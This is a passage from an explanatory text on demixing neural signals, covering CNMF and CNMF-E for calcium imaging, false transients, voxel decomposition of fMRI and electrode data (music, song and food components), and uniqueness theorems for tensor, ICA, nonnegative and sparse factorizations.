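Pnevmatikakis and colleagues proposed constrained nonnegative matrix factorization (CNMF) instead. With d pixels, T frames and K neurons, the model is

Y = AC + bfᵀ + E

Y is the movie, with one row per pixel and one column per frame. Each column of A is one neuron's footprint, which is its brightness in each pixel, and each row of C is one neuron's trace. The footprints correspond to the loadings in earlier sections, with pixels in place of neurons. The background is a fixed image b whose overall brightness f varies over time, and E is noise.

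A, C, b and f can't be negative, but this isn't enough to determine the answer. The three-pixel movie also has this exact nonnegative factorization:

| | Footprint (pixels 1, 2, 3) | Trace (frames 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 8, 4, 0, 0 |
| Component 2 | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 0, 0, 4, 2 |

Here the second component has spread into pixel 1, and the first one's fluorescence stops abruptly in frame 3. An indicator can't do that. CNMF excludes such solutions by modelling each trace as

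c(t) = γc(t − 1) + s(t), with s(t) ≥ 0

where s is the spiking activity and γ is the fraction of fluorescence that remains after one frame. With γ = 0.5, the first trace above would need a spike of −2 in frame 3. In this example, the true factorization is the only one with two components that satisfies both constraints, apart from the order and scale of the components. If the indicator also rises slowly, a second term for c(t − 2) can describe the rise.

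CNMF also looks for compact footprints and few spikes. Most sparse methods, including sparse component analysis, require someone to choose a penalty weight. CNMF instead estimates the noise in each pixel from the high frequencies, where the slow calcium signal contributes little, then finds the sparsest footprints and spikes that leave no more error than that noise would explain.

1. Estimate the decay and the noise levels.
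2. Find starting points. A greedy search blurs the movie with a spot the size of a cell body and finds the place where this explains the most variance. It fits one component there, subtracts it and repeats the search until it has as many components as the user asked for. For densely packed cells, a slower alternative places a candidate neuron at every pixel and penalizes the number that are active.
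3. Update the footprints with the traces fixed, then the traces with the footprints fixed. Each pixel is a separate small regression on the traces, and a footprint can grow only slightly beyond its previous outline. To update a trace, subtract all the other components and the background from the movie, average what remains over the footprint, and deconvolve.
4. Merge components that overlap and have highly correlated traces, and remove those that contribute little.
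5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The updates can get stuck in a poor solution, so the result depends on the starting points. Pnevmatikakis and colleagues recommend starting with too many components, ranking them by peak brightness in space and time, and discarding the weakest. In a recording from mouse visual cortex, they began with 300 components and eliminated 31 through merging and removal. One neuron had initially been split into three components. However, the merging rule would also combine two real cells that overlap and always fire together.

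The constraints on calcium dynamics and footprint shape are optional. In a recording of a whole zebrafish brain, each frame took about 475 ms, too long to resolve the decay of the calcium signal, so the researchers dropped the model of calcium dynamics. For dendrites, which stretch across the image, they also dropped the requirement that footprints be compact.

### The background in one-photon microscopes

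A two-photon microscope excites the indicator only near its focal point, whereas a one-photon microscope illuminates the whole depth of the tissue, so each pixel also collects a lot of blurred light from above and below. One-photon microscopes can be small enough for a freely moving animal to carry, but their background is a serious problem for CNMF. CNMF models the background with a single time course, but blurred light can fluctuate differently in different parts of the image. Any fluctuation that the background term misses can end up in the cells' traces.

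CNMF-E, an extension for one-photon data, changes this part of the model. It estimates the fluctuating background at pixel i from a ring of pixels around it, whose radius is larger than a cell:

B(i, t) ≈ Σⱼ w(i, j) · B(j, t), for all pixels j on the ring

Blurred light changes gradually across the image, so it is similar on the ring and at the centre. A cell at the centre doesn't reach the ring, and the algorithm subtracts its current estimates of the other cells before fitting the weights w. The assumption that blurred light changes gradually can fail where the background has fine detail, for example around blood vessels.

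*Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals from microendoscopic video* introduced CNMF-E and compared it with PCA/ICA on several recordings. One measure was the signal-to-noise ratio of a trace y, ‖c‖²/‖y − c‖², where c is y after deconvolution has removed the noise. This ratio measures how closely a trace follows the expected rise and decay, but not whether the activity belongs to the right cell. The contaminated trace for cell 2 in the three-pixel movie follows the decay exactly, so its ratio would be infinite.

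### CaImAn and Suite2p

Most laboratories use these methods through software packages. CaImAn is an open-source library with CNMF, CNMF-E, and tools for correcting motion and matching cells between sessions. Suite2p is faster but separates cells less completely. According to *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, it averages the pixels in each cell's region and subtracts 0.7 times the brightness of the surrounding neuropil. That factor is the same for every cell, so if contamination varies, the correction will be too strong for some cells and too weak for others. *Retrieval-Augmented Visual Prompting* (2026) still describes CNMF as highly accurate but computationally demanding.

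Researchers also check the output by hand. *CortexCAM*, a 2026 study of freely moving mice, ran Suite2p and kept a region only if it was distinct from its neighbours, well separated from blood vessels, and had a trace with sharp peaks and a gradual decay. *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI* used CNMF-E and similar criteria to obtain 236 neurons from five mice, and excluded four other animals with too few cells. Such checks can remove blood vessels and motion artefacts, but they can miss contamination from a neighbouring neuron, because its activity also has sharp peaks and a gradual decay.

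### How accurate is the extraction?

#### Simulated movies

We know the true spiking in a simulated movie, so we can check the recovered spiking against it. Pnevmatikakis and colleagues did this with two heavily overlapping neurons and a lot of noise.

| Method | Correlation, neuron 1 | Correlation, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CNMF | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Nonnegative factorization without the extra constraints | 0.752 | 0.817 |
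| PCA/ICA | 0.766 | 0.755 |

In simulations with ten neurons, CNMF's performance also declined less as noise increased. The simulated movies matched CNMF's assumptions of Gaussian noise and a uniform background with one time course, so real movies are likely to be harder.

#### Known spikes

The researchers tested deconvolution on 207 motor neurons from an isolated spinal cord. They triggered spikes by stimulating the neurons' axons, so they knew roughly when each cell fired. For the example cell, CNMF's deconvolution had a correlation of 0.34 with the known spikes. A slower statistical method that also adjusts the decay time reached 0.51, and it did better than CNMF for almost every cell.

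These figures are far below those from the simulation, partly because of the test itself. The correlation drops sharply if a spike is assigned to the wrong frame, and both methods improved with wider time bins. Any spontaneous spikes would also count as errors, because the reference contains only the triggered ones. The experiment tests spike recovery from a single cell's trace, so it provides little evidence about overlapping cells. Recording from two overlapping neurons with an electrode on each would test demixing better, but Pnevmatikakis and colleagues note that recordings of many neurons with known spikes are scarce.

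#### Human annotators

Researchers usually check whether an algorithm has found the right cells by comparing its results with outlines drawn by people. CaImAn's developers collected annotations from several people for nine two-photon data sets from mice, because people don't always agree on what counts as a cell. Their summary in World Wide's *Motion Correction* reports near-human performance at locating active neurons. Even an algorithm that agreed perfectly with the annotators on locations could extract the wrong activity traces, which later analyses use.

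#### Comparing packages on the same movie

*Optical Neuroimage Studio (OptiNiSt)*, a 2025 paper on a software framework, compares three algorithms on one two-photon movie. CaImAn's CNMF found 47 cells, Suite2p found 55 and LCCD found 33. Even for eight cells that all three detected, the traces differed, and three of CNMF's looked quite different from the others. The choice of package can therefore matter for individual neurons, but the comparison used mostly default settings and had no ground truth, so it doesn't establish which package was right.

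The ocular dominance study, also from 2025, tested whether that choice changed a scientific conclusion. It found clusters of neurons in mouse visual cortex that preferred the eye on the same side of the head, and the clusters were similar with Suite2p and CaImAn. However, it notes that neurons can look more selective with CaImAn because CaImAn favours sparse activity. So the choice seems not to affect the clusters, but it might affect a count of neurons with mixed selectivity, which depends on how selective each neuron appears.

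### False transients

A transient is the brief rise in fluorescence that follows one or more spikes. If the algorithm misses a cell, some of the light from that cell's transients may end up in the trace of a detected neighbour. In the three-pixel movie, suppose the algorithm has found only cell 1. The best fit to frame 3 then gives cell 1 a brightness of 4 instead of 2, and deconvolution turns the excess into a false spike.

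Gauthier, Koay and colleagues (2022) found that popular algorithms often assign 10–20% of transients to the wrong cell (*Detecting and correcting false transients in calcium imaging*). They diagnose the error by comparing the image of each transient with the cell's footprint. For cell 1's real spike, the new light is (8, 8, 0), which has a correlation of 1 with the footprint (1, 1, 0). In frame 3, the new light is (0, 4, 4) after what remains of the first spike is subtracted, and its correlation with the footprint is −0.5. People can make the same comparison by eye, and two graders independently classified 1,834 transients for the study.

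Their correction, called SEUDO, fits each frame with the cell's footprint plus a sparse set of small blobs, which can absorb light from unidentified cells. In frame 3, blobs over pixels 2 and 3 could account for the missing cell's light, leaving cell 1 at its true brightness of 2. If the penalty on blobs is too weak, they can also absorb real activity.

These errors can change a study's conclusions. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In one data set, removing the contamination reduced the number of place cells identified by 15%, and 19% of place fields (the locations where the cells fire) moved by more than 10 cm. Contamination can also make neurons appear to have mixed selectivity. If one cell responds only to the stimulus and an overlapping cell only to the decision, a trace that contains light from both will seem to respond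 to both. Demixing the population afterwards might recover the two signals, but it would still be wrong to conclude that single neurons mix them.

Several other corrections use the same spatial information in different ways.

- *realSEUDO for real-time calcium imaging analysis* (2024) adapts SEUDO to process more than 30 frames per second and adds newly found cells during the recording.
- *Network instability dynamics drive a transient bursting period in the developing hippocampus* matches each transient to a template of the cell. The templates are ring-shaped, because the fluorescence of an active cell changes mainly around its edge.
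- *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization* models the measured traces of a cell and its surroundings as nonnegative mixtures of clean ones. The measured traces are themselves a perfect solution to this problem, with no mixing at all, so the method needs an additional penalty to exclude it.

Cleaning traces without using the cells' shapes can do more harm than good. Adedayo (2026), in *Blind Source Separation Can Distort Behavior and Connectivity Analyses of Calcium Transients*, applied ICA and related methods to traces after extraction, removed some components and rebuilt the traces from the rest. In simulations with known connections between neurons, three families of algorithms recovered the connections from the uncleaned traces with median F1 scores of 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 means finding all the true connections and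 no false ones. After cleaning, the median was 0 for all three, because the algorithms found almost no connections. In zebrafish recordings, the same kind of cleaning made the estimated networks denser instead, so we can't simply correct for the bias. An automatic rule chose which components to keep, and a better rule might do less damage.

### Which constraints come from physics?

Most of CNMF's assumptions describe light, cells or the calcium indicator, so they are much safer than those of a method that looks for abstract signals.

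| Constraint | Why it holds for cells | Counterpart for an abstract variable |
|---|---|---|
| No negative values | Cells add light and can't subtract it | Often false, since a decision can raise one neuron's rate and lower another's |
| Compact footprints | A cell body occupies one small region of known size | None in general, since neurons that carry the same signal need not be neighbours |
| Sharp rise, exponential decay | The indicator's chemistry | No response shape known in advance |
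| Few spikes | Many neurons fire only intermittently | Plausible for some processes, such as preparing and executing a reach |
| Noise level | Noise is fast and the calcium signal is slow | Repeated trials give an estimate, but variation between trials can also be signal |

The decay model treats fluorescence as the sum of the responses to individual spikes. This did not hold for strong bursts in the motor neuron recordings, but correcting for it made no significant difference to the recovered spikes. The background model is less robust, which is why CNMF-E was needed. *Deterministic Temporal Embedding for Calcium Imaging Trace Extraction* (2026) notes that these methods work best when their models of the cells and the background match the type of imaging.

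Some methods for abstract signals use constraints of a similar form. DUNL, for instance, models sparse events with recurring response shapes, much as CNMF models spikes followed by a decay. But DUNL has to learn the shapes from the same data it decomposes, whereas the decay of an indicator can be measured separately. Researchers can also label cell nuclei in a second colour, but they have no comparable label for a decision signal. The nuclear label provides a check that doesn't depend on any decomposition, because it shows where the cells are, including those that never fired during the recording.

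## What did voxel decomposition find in human cortex?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has the problem of shared pixels on a much larger scale. It measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so if two groups with different preferences share a voxel, its response is a blend of theirs. Voxel decomposition is used to estimate each group's response separately. But a group of neurons has no known shape or decay time, so the method can't use the physical constraints that help demix calcium imaging data.

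### Shared profiles and uneven loadings

Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, developed the method for auditory cortex. It again uses the factorization X ≈ ZV, with one row of X per sound and one column per voxel. Each column of Z is one component's response profile across all the sounds, and V holds the components' loadings on each voxel. X includes the voxels of all participants, so participants share the same profiles but can differ in their loadings. The algorithm receives no sound categories or voxel positions, so if a component prefers one category or concentrates in one region, that pattern must come from the responses.

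Something still has to fix the rotation. Norman-Haignere and colleagues assumed that a component's loadings across voxels do not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so blending two components should make their loadings look more Gaussian. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and positive when most values are close to the average and a few are far from it. Suppose two components have independent loadings with equal variance and an excess kurtosis of 6. Rotating the axes by an angle θ gives loadings with an excess kurtosis of

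6(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

which falls from 6 at the true axes to 3 at 45°. The least Gaussian axes are the true ones here.

The assumption is plausible where neurons with similar preferences cluster together, because a component then loads strongly on a few voxels and weakly on the rest. The algorithm is a form of ICA that starts from PCA, as in calcium imaging. It scales the loadings of the retained components to equal variance, then rotates the components two at a time until no rotation makes the loadings less Gaussian. It measures how non-Gaussian the loadings are with entropy instead of kurtosis, so it can also detect skewed loadings.

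This procedure forces the loadings of different components to be uncorrelated, which would be wrong if two groups of neurons tended to share the same voxels. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a second algorithm, which assumes a skewed distribution of loadings but lets them correlate. It returned very similar profiles and loadings.

### Six components in auditory cortex

Ten people listened to 165 everyday sounds, each two seconds long, such as typing, a flushing toilet and a pop song. Most were sounds that volunteers had rated as the most frequently heard, and five were speech in foreign languages. The analysis included 11,065 voxels with reliable responses. Six components explained more than 80% of the variance that replicated between scans. Using six also predicted left-out data best, so further components mostly fitted noise.

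Acoustic measures explained 67–86% of the variance in the response profiles of the first four components. One component responded most strongly to low frequencies, one to high frequencies, one to rapid changes in the sound, and one to sounds with pitch. The two frequency components served as a positive control, because their loadings were concentrated in the parts of primary auditory cortex known to respond most strongly to those frequencies.

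The acoustic measures added little to what the sound categories explained about the other two components. One responded to speech, and at least as strongly to foreign speech as to the listeners' native English, so its response doesn't seem to depend on meaning. The other responded to music. Listeners had categorized 28 of its top 30 sounds as music, and the remaining two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

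Norman-Haignere and colleagues tested these two components on new sounds. They cut speech and music into 30-millisecond segments and reordered them, which keeps the short-term acoustics but destroys longer patterns such as words and melodies. Eight of the ten listeners heard the intact and scrambled versions. The researchers kept the loadings from the first experiment and used them to calculate each component's response to the new sounds. Scrambling speech lowered the speech component's response, scrambling music lowered the music component's response, and the other four components' responses barely changed. These results are much better evidence than tuning in the original data, because the new responses did not influence the loadings. The same group also applied the six components to new sounds in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*.

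### Why voxel averages had hidden the music response

Few earlier fMRI studies had found a strong preference for music. Suppose a voxel contains equal parts of a music component, which responds with 1 to music and 0 to speech, and a pitch component, which responds with 1 to both. The voxel responds with 1 to music and 0.5 to speech, which looks like a weak preference for music, or perhaps just a preference for pitch.

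The data fit this explanation. In the 10% of voxels with the most significant loadings on the speech component, that component accounted for 70% of the total loading. In the equivalent voxels for music, the music component accounted for only 49%, and the pitch component for another 20%. Speech-selective neurons seem to be more spatially separate from other neurons than music-selective neurons are, which would explain why standard methods had found the speech response but mostly missed the music response.

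But if no voxel showed such a clean preference for music, the preference might exist only in the factorization. More fMRI data of the same kind can't settle this, although they can show whether the component is stable across people.

Boebinger, Norman-Haignere and colleagues (2021), in *Music-selective neural populations arise without musical training*, applied voxel decomposition to responses to 192 sounds. Listeners in the original study had had no formal musical training in the previous five years, but some could have had lessons before that. The new study scanned ten people with almost no training and ten with a lot, and found a very similar music component in the untrained group. They also report that the component responded strongly to music from unfamiliar genres and to music with rhythm but little pitch. The strong response to music with little pitch makes it hard to reinterpret the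 music component as a pitch component. However, people without training have heard music all their lives, so the study doesn't show that the response is innate.

### Electrodes on the brain surface

Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022), in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, played the original 165 sounds to 15 patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for clinical reasons, and analysed 272 electrodes with reliable responses. Electrodes measure responses more finely than fMRI and also record how they unfold during each sound, which fMRI is too slow to do. The researchers replaced the non-Gaussian criterion with constraints suited to these data. Responses and loadings had to be nonnegative, and each time course consisted of sparse events blurred by a smooth curve, much like the spikes and decay in CNMF.

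The data supported about 15 components, ten of them reliable. Two responded almost only to speech. One responded to music and more weakly to speech, and the researchers suspect the speech response comes from imperfect demixing. A fourth, new component responded almost exclusively to music with singing.

A blend of speech and music signals would also respond most to singing. The researchers ruled this out by showing that the response to sung music exceeded the sum of the responses to speech and instrumental music. The song component hardly responded to synthetic versions of songs that matched the originals in frequency content and rates of change but lacked structure such as syllables.

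Single electrodes provide the most direct evidence that this selectivity is not an artifact of factorization, because their responses can be seen without it. The researchers used one part of the data to select electrodes and another to test them. They found 173 electrodes selective for speech, 11 for music and 7 for song, and all the music and song electrodes kept their preference in the test data. Each electrode still pools the activity of many neurons.

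The researchers found a nearly identical song component when they excluded the seven song electrodes, and the component also remained when they removed any one patient. When they removed all three patients who had song electrodes, which left 150 electrodes, the unsupervised method no longer found the component, though a regression that used the song labels still did. The signal was therefore present in the remaining patients, but the statistical constraints were not enough to isolate it from so few electrodes.

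The electrode components also predicted more than 95% of the explainable variance in the speech and music profiles from fMRI. This shows that the two kinds of recording contain the same signals, but it is weaker evidence that the axes are right, because a rotated set of electrode components could predict the profiles about as well.

Another study with electrodes inside the brain, *Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks*, reached a different conclusion. In 18 patients, most regions showed shared processing of speech and music. The disagreement is partly about how to define selectivity. The study counted a region as selective in a patient only if all of its responsive recording sites preferred the same category, so a region with speech sites next to music sites counted as shared. Voxel decomposition was designed for this kind of overlap. The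 study's result is a good argument against dividing auditory cortex into a speech region and a music region, but it doesn't rule out separate groups of neurons within one region.

### A food component in visual cortex

Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, applied voxel decomposition to the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and helps us recognize what we see. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000–10,000 photographs over 30–40 scanning sessions. Most of the photographs differed between participants, so they decomposed each person's data separately, then matched components across participants by their responses to the images everyone saw.

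The researchers chose nonnegative matrix factorization after a pilot analysis with ICA returned components that mixed positive and negative responses. Neurons in this pathway usually respond to an image by becoming more active, and if a loading stands for the share of a voxel that a group of neurons occupies, it can't be negative. A score similar to the Akaike criterion gave about 20 components per person, five of which were consistent across people. Those five, as found in the first four participants, explained about half of the replicable variance in the reliable voxels of the other four. The researchers had set aside the second group's data until they registered their hypotheses.

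Four of the five components responded most to scenes, faces, text and bodies, respectively, all known from earlier work on this pathway. The fifth responded most to food, which was unexpected. An earlier search for food selectivity had compared food textures with similar nonfood textures and found no difference. Khosla and colleagues attribute that null result to mixing within voxels. The food component's profile correlated with ratings of how salient the food was at 0.53, compared with 0.41 for the average of the voxels that loaded most strongly on it. For faces, the component and the voxels did equally well on this measure.

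#### Controls for colour and shape

Photographs of food tend to have warm colours, rounded shapes and rich texture, so the component might have been responding to these features rather than to food itself. Khosla and colleagues tested this in several ways.

- After they removed what colour, curvature and texture measures could explain, the correlation with food ratings was still 0.58. With food ratings removed instead, the correlation with a measure of warm, object-like colour was only 0.16.
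- Food in cool colours produced a stronger response than other things in warm colours, in every participant.
- They paired food and nonfood images that looked alike to an artificial vision network, with similar features in similar places. The food images still produced a stronger response.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the component's response to any image. Its predictions for new images correlated with the measured responses at 0.83. Out of 1.2 million photographs, the 1,000 with the highest predicted responses all contained food, even when the model received them in greyscale. This search covered far more images than anyone could show in a scanner, but it produced only predicted responses. If food and something else always appeared together in the training photographs, the model could have learned to respond to both.

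The food component's loadings also correlated at about 0.4 with a map of how strongly each voxel responded to saturated colours in nonfood images. Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2023), in *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, found the same overlap by starting with regions that respond to colour. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, identified two food-selective regions and also tested them with greyscale images. Both groups worked with individual voxels, so the food response isn't a product of nonnegative factorization. But all three studies used the Natural Scenes Dataset, so the shared result could still reflect a peculiarity of its photographs or participants.

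### How much depends on the analyst's choices?

None of these methods can find a component for a category that the experimenter left out of the stimuli. Frequent categories might also get their own components just because they are frequent, but frequency alone can't explain Khosla and colleagues' results. When they repeated the analysis on equal numbers of images from nine categories, including faces, food, airplanes, clocks and giraffes, only faces and food produced strongly selective components. The food component appeared even though they had chosen food images that looked as different from one another as possible. A food component also appeared in a separate fMRI data set, but not when they analysed other visual areas' responses to the same photographs.

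The auditory profiles also changed little when the analysis used random subsets of 100 of the 165 sounds. The new profiles correlated with the originals at more than 0.95, which suggests that the results don't depend on a few individual sounds. But the random subsets contained the same kinds of sounds as the full set, so this test doesn't show whether the profiles depend on the kinds of sounds chosen.

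The number of components is harder to interpret. Norman-Haignere and colleagues warned in 2015 that finding six components did not mean auditory cortex had six dimensions, because the number also depended on the scanner's resolution, the noise and the choice of sounds. The later work on song confirmed this, since none of the fMRI components was selective for song, yet the voxels contained a weak song signal that the six components did not capture. The same problem may affect visual cortex, where Khosla and colleagues found no component for animals or small objects. They suggest that other components might better explain earlier reports of such selectivity, but the selectivity could also be too weak to get a component of its own.

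The statistical assumption is better supported in auditory cortex than in visual cortex, because the loadings of all six auditory components were clearly non-Gaussian in independent data. This doesn't prove that the axes are correct, since even the 45° blend in the example above had an excess kurtosis of 3. Better evidence for the axes is that an analysis of the electrode data under different constraints found similar speech and music responses.

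In visual cortex, the choice of method changed the components. Nonnegativity is also less natural for voxel responses than for calcium imaging, where zero means no light. To remove negative values, Khosla and colleagues subtracted each voxel's lowest response from all its responses. Zero in their data therefore means the voxel's weakest response to any image, and a drop below the resting level can still count as a positive response. The voxel-based studies make it unlikely that this subtraction created the food response, but it could affect how selective the food component looks.

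### Naming a component from its top stimuli

Researchers usually name a component by looking at the stimuli that drive it most, but those stimuli alone aren't enough to confirm the name. A "food component" whose top images all contain food might respond weakly to other pictures of food, or its strong responses might depend on something else that the top images share.

Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, tested whether the component is selective for food in six new people. They used 50 of the original photographs to estimate the component's loadings in each person, then measured its response to other images. In natural scenes, it again responded more to food than to other things, and the responses were very similar in greyscale. The difference was smaller for tabletops and other scenes within arm's reach. For objects cut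 out and placed on a white background, they found no greater response to food.

A component selective for food in general should have passed a test as simple as the cut-outs. Fang and colleagues conclude that the component does not respond selectively to all images of food and may depend on the surroundings. The earlier controls could easily have missed this, because most of them compared photographs of whole scenes. Ranking a million images by predicted response did not reveal it either, because food with a weak predicted response would have ranked lower.

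*Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposes an alternative, that visual cortex represents food as one kind of object that we pick up and use, like a tool. The paper notes that the three studies of the Natural Scenes Dataset did not report a response to tools, although the photographs include scissors and cutlery. Khosla and colleagues had suggested that tool responses may lie on the side of the brain, outside the area they analysed. The 2024 tabletop result is some evidence that graspability is not the whole explanation, because tabletops without food usually also hold things to pick up. A more direct test would measure the component's response to food and tools of similar size and shape, both in scenes and on a plain background.

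The label "music" is better supported than the label "song". It has held up against more alternative explanations, including in tests with the scrambled sounds and the music with little pitch. Every song among the 165 sounds had instrumental backing, so those recordings can't show whether the song component would respond as strongly to unaccompanied singing.

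## When does the data determine a single decomposition?

The voxel studies needed statistical constraints to fix their axes because the factorizations ZV and (ZQ)(Q⁻¹V) fit the data equally well for any invertible matrix Q. A constraint removes this ambiguity only if every Q it allows just reorders and rescales the components. Uniqueness theorems give conditions for this, mostly for noiseless data that follow the model exactly.

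### Tensors

For tensor component analysis (TCA), the main result is a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a set of vectors, the largest k such that every choice of k of them is linearly independent. A single pair of proportional vectors lowers the k-rank to 1, however different the others are. Write kA, kB and kC for the k-ranks of the neuron loadings, time courses and trial factors. With R components, the decomposition is unique apart from order and scale if

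kA + kB + kC ≥ 2R + 2

The earlier example with two neurons, two time points and two trials just meets the condition, with 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. For R = 3, full k-ranks sum to 9, above the required 8. If two of the three components have proportional trial factors, kC drops to 1 and the sum to 7, so the condition no longer guarantees a unique decomposition.

The decomposition is ambiguous in this case because components with proportional trial factors can be mixed freely, although failing the condition doesn't always cause ambiguity. If the three sets of loadings are linearly independent, and so are the three time courses, the third component is still determined.

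The idea behind the proof is to add up the trials with different weights. Each choice of weights gives one neuron-by-time table, in which some components may cancel. If the loadings are linearly independent and the time courses are too, the rank of the table is the number of components that remain. With three components, weights that give a table of rank one must therefore cancel exactly two. Any other decomposition of the same data must give the same rank for every choice of weights, so its components must cancel at the same weights, and it must therefore have the same trial factors.

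Kruskal's condition can hold even with more components than neurons. With four neurons, four time points and four trials, if all three k-ranks are 4, their sum is 12, which is enough for five components. A matrix factorization with more components than neurons would need an extra constraint, such as sparsity, to be unique.

The argument fails for sliceTCA because a slice can have any rank. If we unfold the tensor into a table with one row per trial, the trial-slicing components are an ordinary matrix factorization of it, and an invertible Q can mix them. The same holds for the other two types. Activity can also move between types, so sliceTCA needs extra conventions to pick one solution.

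### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) determines the sources if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian and their loadings are linearly independent. In the two-neuron example, ICA can separate stimulus and decision even if they are independent and equally strong, which PCA can't do. ICA can use the fact that r₁ = s + d and r₂ = s − d aren't independent, since r₂ is always 0 when r₁ is 2 or −2.

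The general reason is a theorem by Darmois and Skitovich. If two weighted sums of independent sources are independent of each other, any source that appears in both sums must be Gaussian. Two sums that share a non-Gaussian source are therefore always dependent, and ICA can detect that dependence. Two Gaussian sources of equal variance form a circular cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. A single Gaussian source causes no ambiguity because there is no other Gaussian source to mix it with.

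### Nonnegative factors

With nonnegative factors, the population's activity at every moment lies inside a cone whose edges are the loadings. The cone can't extend into the region where a neuron's rate or loading would be negative. If there is room between the data and that boundary, more than one cone fits.

For example, let two components have loadings (2, 1) and (1, 2) on two neurons, and let the population activity at three moments be (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). The wider cone with edges (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains all three points, so a nonnegative factorization could return the two individual neurons as its components. The recovered cone can also be narrower than the true one. In the three-pixel calcium movie, cell 2 was never active alone, so its edge of the cone could move inwards to the false footprint (0.5, 1.5, 1), which points in the same direction as frame 3, where the pixels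 were 2, 6 and 4.

*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) relies mainly on separability, which means that each component appears somewhere without the others. Suppose that every component is active alone at some moment and also has a neuron that responds to it alone. At those moments, the rows of ZQ are rescaled rows of Q. Since ZQ must be nonnegative, Q can't have negative entries. The neurons that respond to only one component rule out negative entries in Q⁻¹ for the same reason. A nonnegative matrix with a nonnegative inverse can only reorder and rescale the components, so the factorization is otherwise unique.

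A weaker requirement, the sufficiently-scattered condition, doesn't need any component to appear alone. With three components, dividing their activities at each moment by their sum places that moment inside an equilateral triangle. Separability requires data at all three corners, where only one component is active. For the data to be sufficiently scattered, the smallest convex shape around them has to contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, with a further technical condition on where the shape and the circle touch the triangle's sides. If the loadings also meet this condition across neurons, the factorization is unique.

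These conditions suit calcium imaging much better than populations with mixed selectivity. If every neuron has a positive loading on every component, the factorization is never unique, because we can always subtract a little of one component's loadings from another's and adjust the activities to compensate.

### Sparse codes and sparse dictionaries

An overcomplete dictionary poses two problems, finding the code when the dictionary is known and finding the dictionary itself.

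When the dictionary is known, a condition for a unique decomposition can be stated using its spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If at most k sources are active at once and the spark is greater than 2k, only one code with k or fewer active sources fits each data point. If two different codes of this kind produced the same activity, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and produce zero activity. Then 2k or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

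The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a spark of 3, which is enough to guarantee a single decomposition for k = 1 active source but not for k = 2. For example, the point (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first plus the third. In N dimensions the spark can't exceed N + 1, so the guarantee covers at most N/2 active sources.

In *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?* (2015), Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer extended the result to unknown dictionaries. They showed that if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the samples are numerous and varied enough, no other dictionary of the same size can reproduce the data with equally sparse codes, apart from reorderings and rescalings of the true one. Geometrically, each set of k directions spans a subspace, and the data fill a collection of these subspaces.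 When two sets share one direction, their subspaces meet only along that line, so the individual directions can be recovered from the intersections.

The general guarantee can require a very large number of samples, because they must cover every possible set of k directions. There are 560 ways to choose 3 directions from 16, but more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 from 4,096, a typical size for a small sparse autoencoder. Even when the sparsest code is unique, finding it is computationally hard in general. The usual substitute is an L1 penalty, which is guaranteed to find that code only under a stronger condition than the one on the spark.

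### When do single neurons follow single variables?

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network trained to classify its inputs encodes the underlying variables z in a recoverable form. In their setup, an unknown invertible function maps z to the input, and the log-odds between any two classes are linear in z. The network's last layer has m units, and n′ independent directions in z affect the class.

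If m is at least n′, the best possible network encodes z linearly, apart from activity that its readout ignores. To predict the right probabilities, the network must match the log-odds between every pair of classes. These log-odds are linear in both z and the units' activity, and they give enough equations to relate the two linearly. If m is smaller than n′, the network can't match all the log-odds, the best encoding is generally nonlinear, and the variables can't be recovered this way. In simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one with two, four or six units but had no advantage with eight or ten.

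#### Nonnegativity and low energy

A linear encoding may still mix the variables. The first way to separate them applies when the class determines the variables, as when someone decides on a digit and then draws it. It requires exactly as many units as variables, and the variables must be nonnegative and exponentially distributed within each class. Under these conditions, Zhou and Klindt prove that, among nonnegative encodings with a fixed total variance within classes, the one with the lowest mean squared activity represents a single variable in each unit.

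Suppose two variables each have a mean and variance of 1 within a class. A unit that follows one of them has a mean square of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that weights both by 0.71 has the same variance, but its mean is 1.41, so its mean square is 3. Mixing raises the energy because the means add. With weights of 0.71 and −0.71, the means would cancel and the mean square would be 1, so without nonnegativity, minimizing energy would favour mixing.

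In simulations with five variables, training often failed to reach this solution. Only 3 of 10 runs reached an average correlation of 0.9 between units and variables within a million updates. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large connection weights, all ten did. However, units that were allowed to be negative also reached 0.97 with weight decay, so the proof may not explain why the units aligned with the variables. Moderate correlations between the variables did little harm. When each variable was equally likely to be positive or negative, the average correlation fell to 0.05.

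#### Sparse recovery

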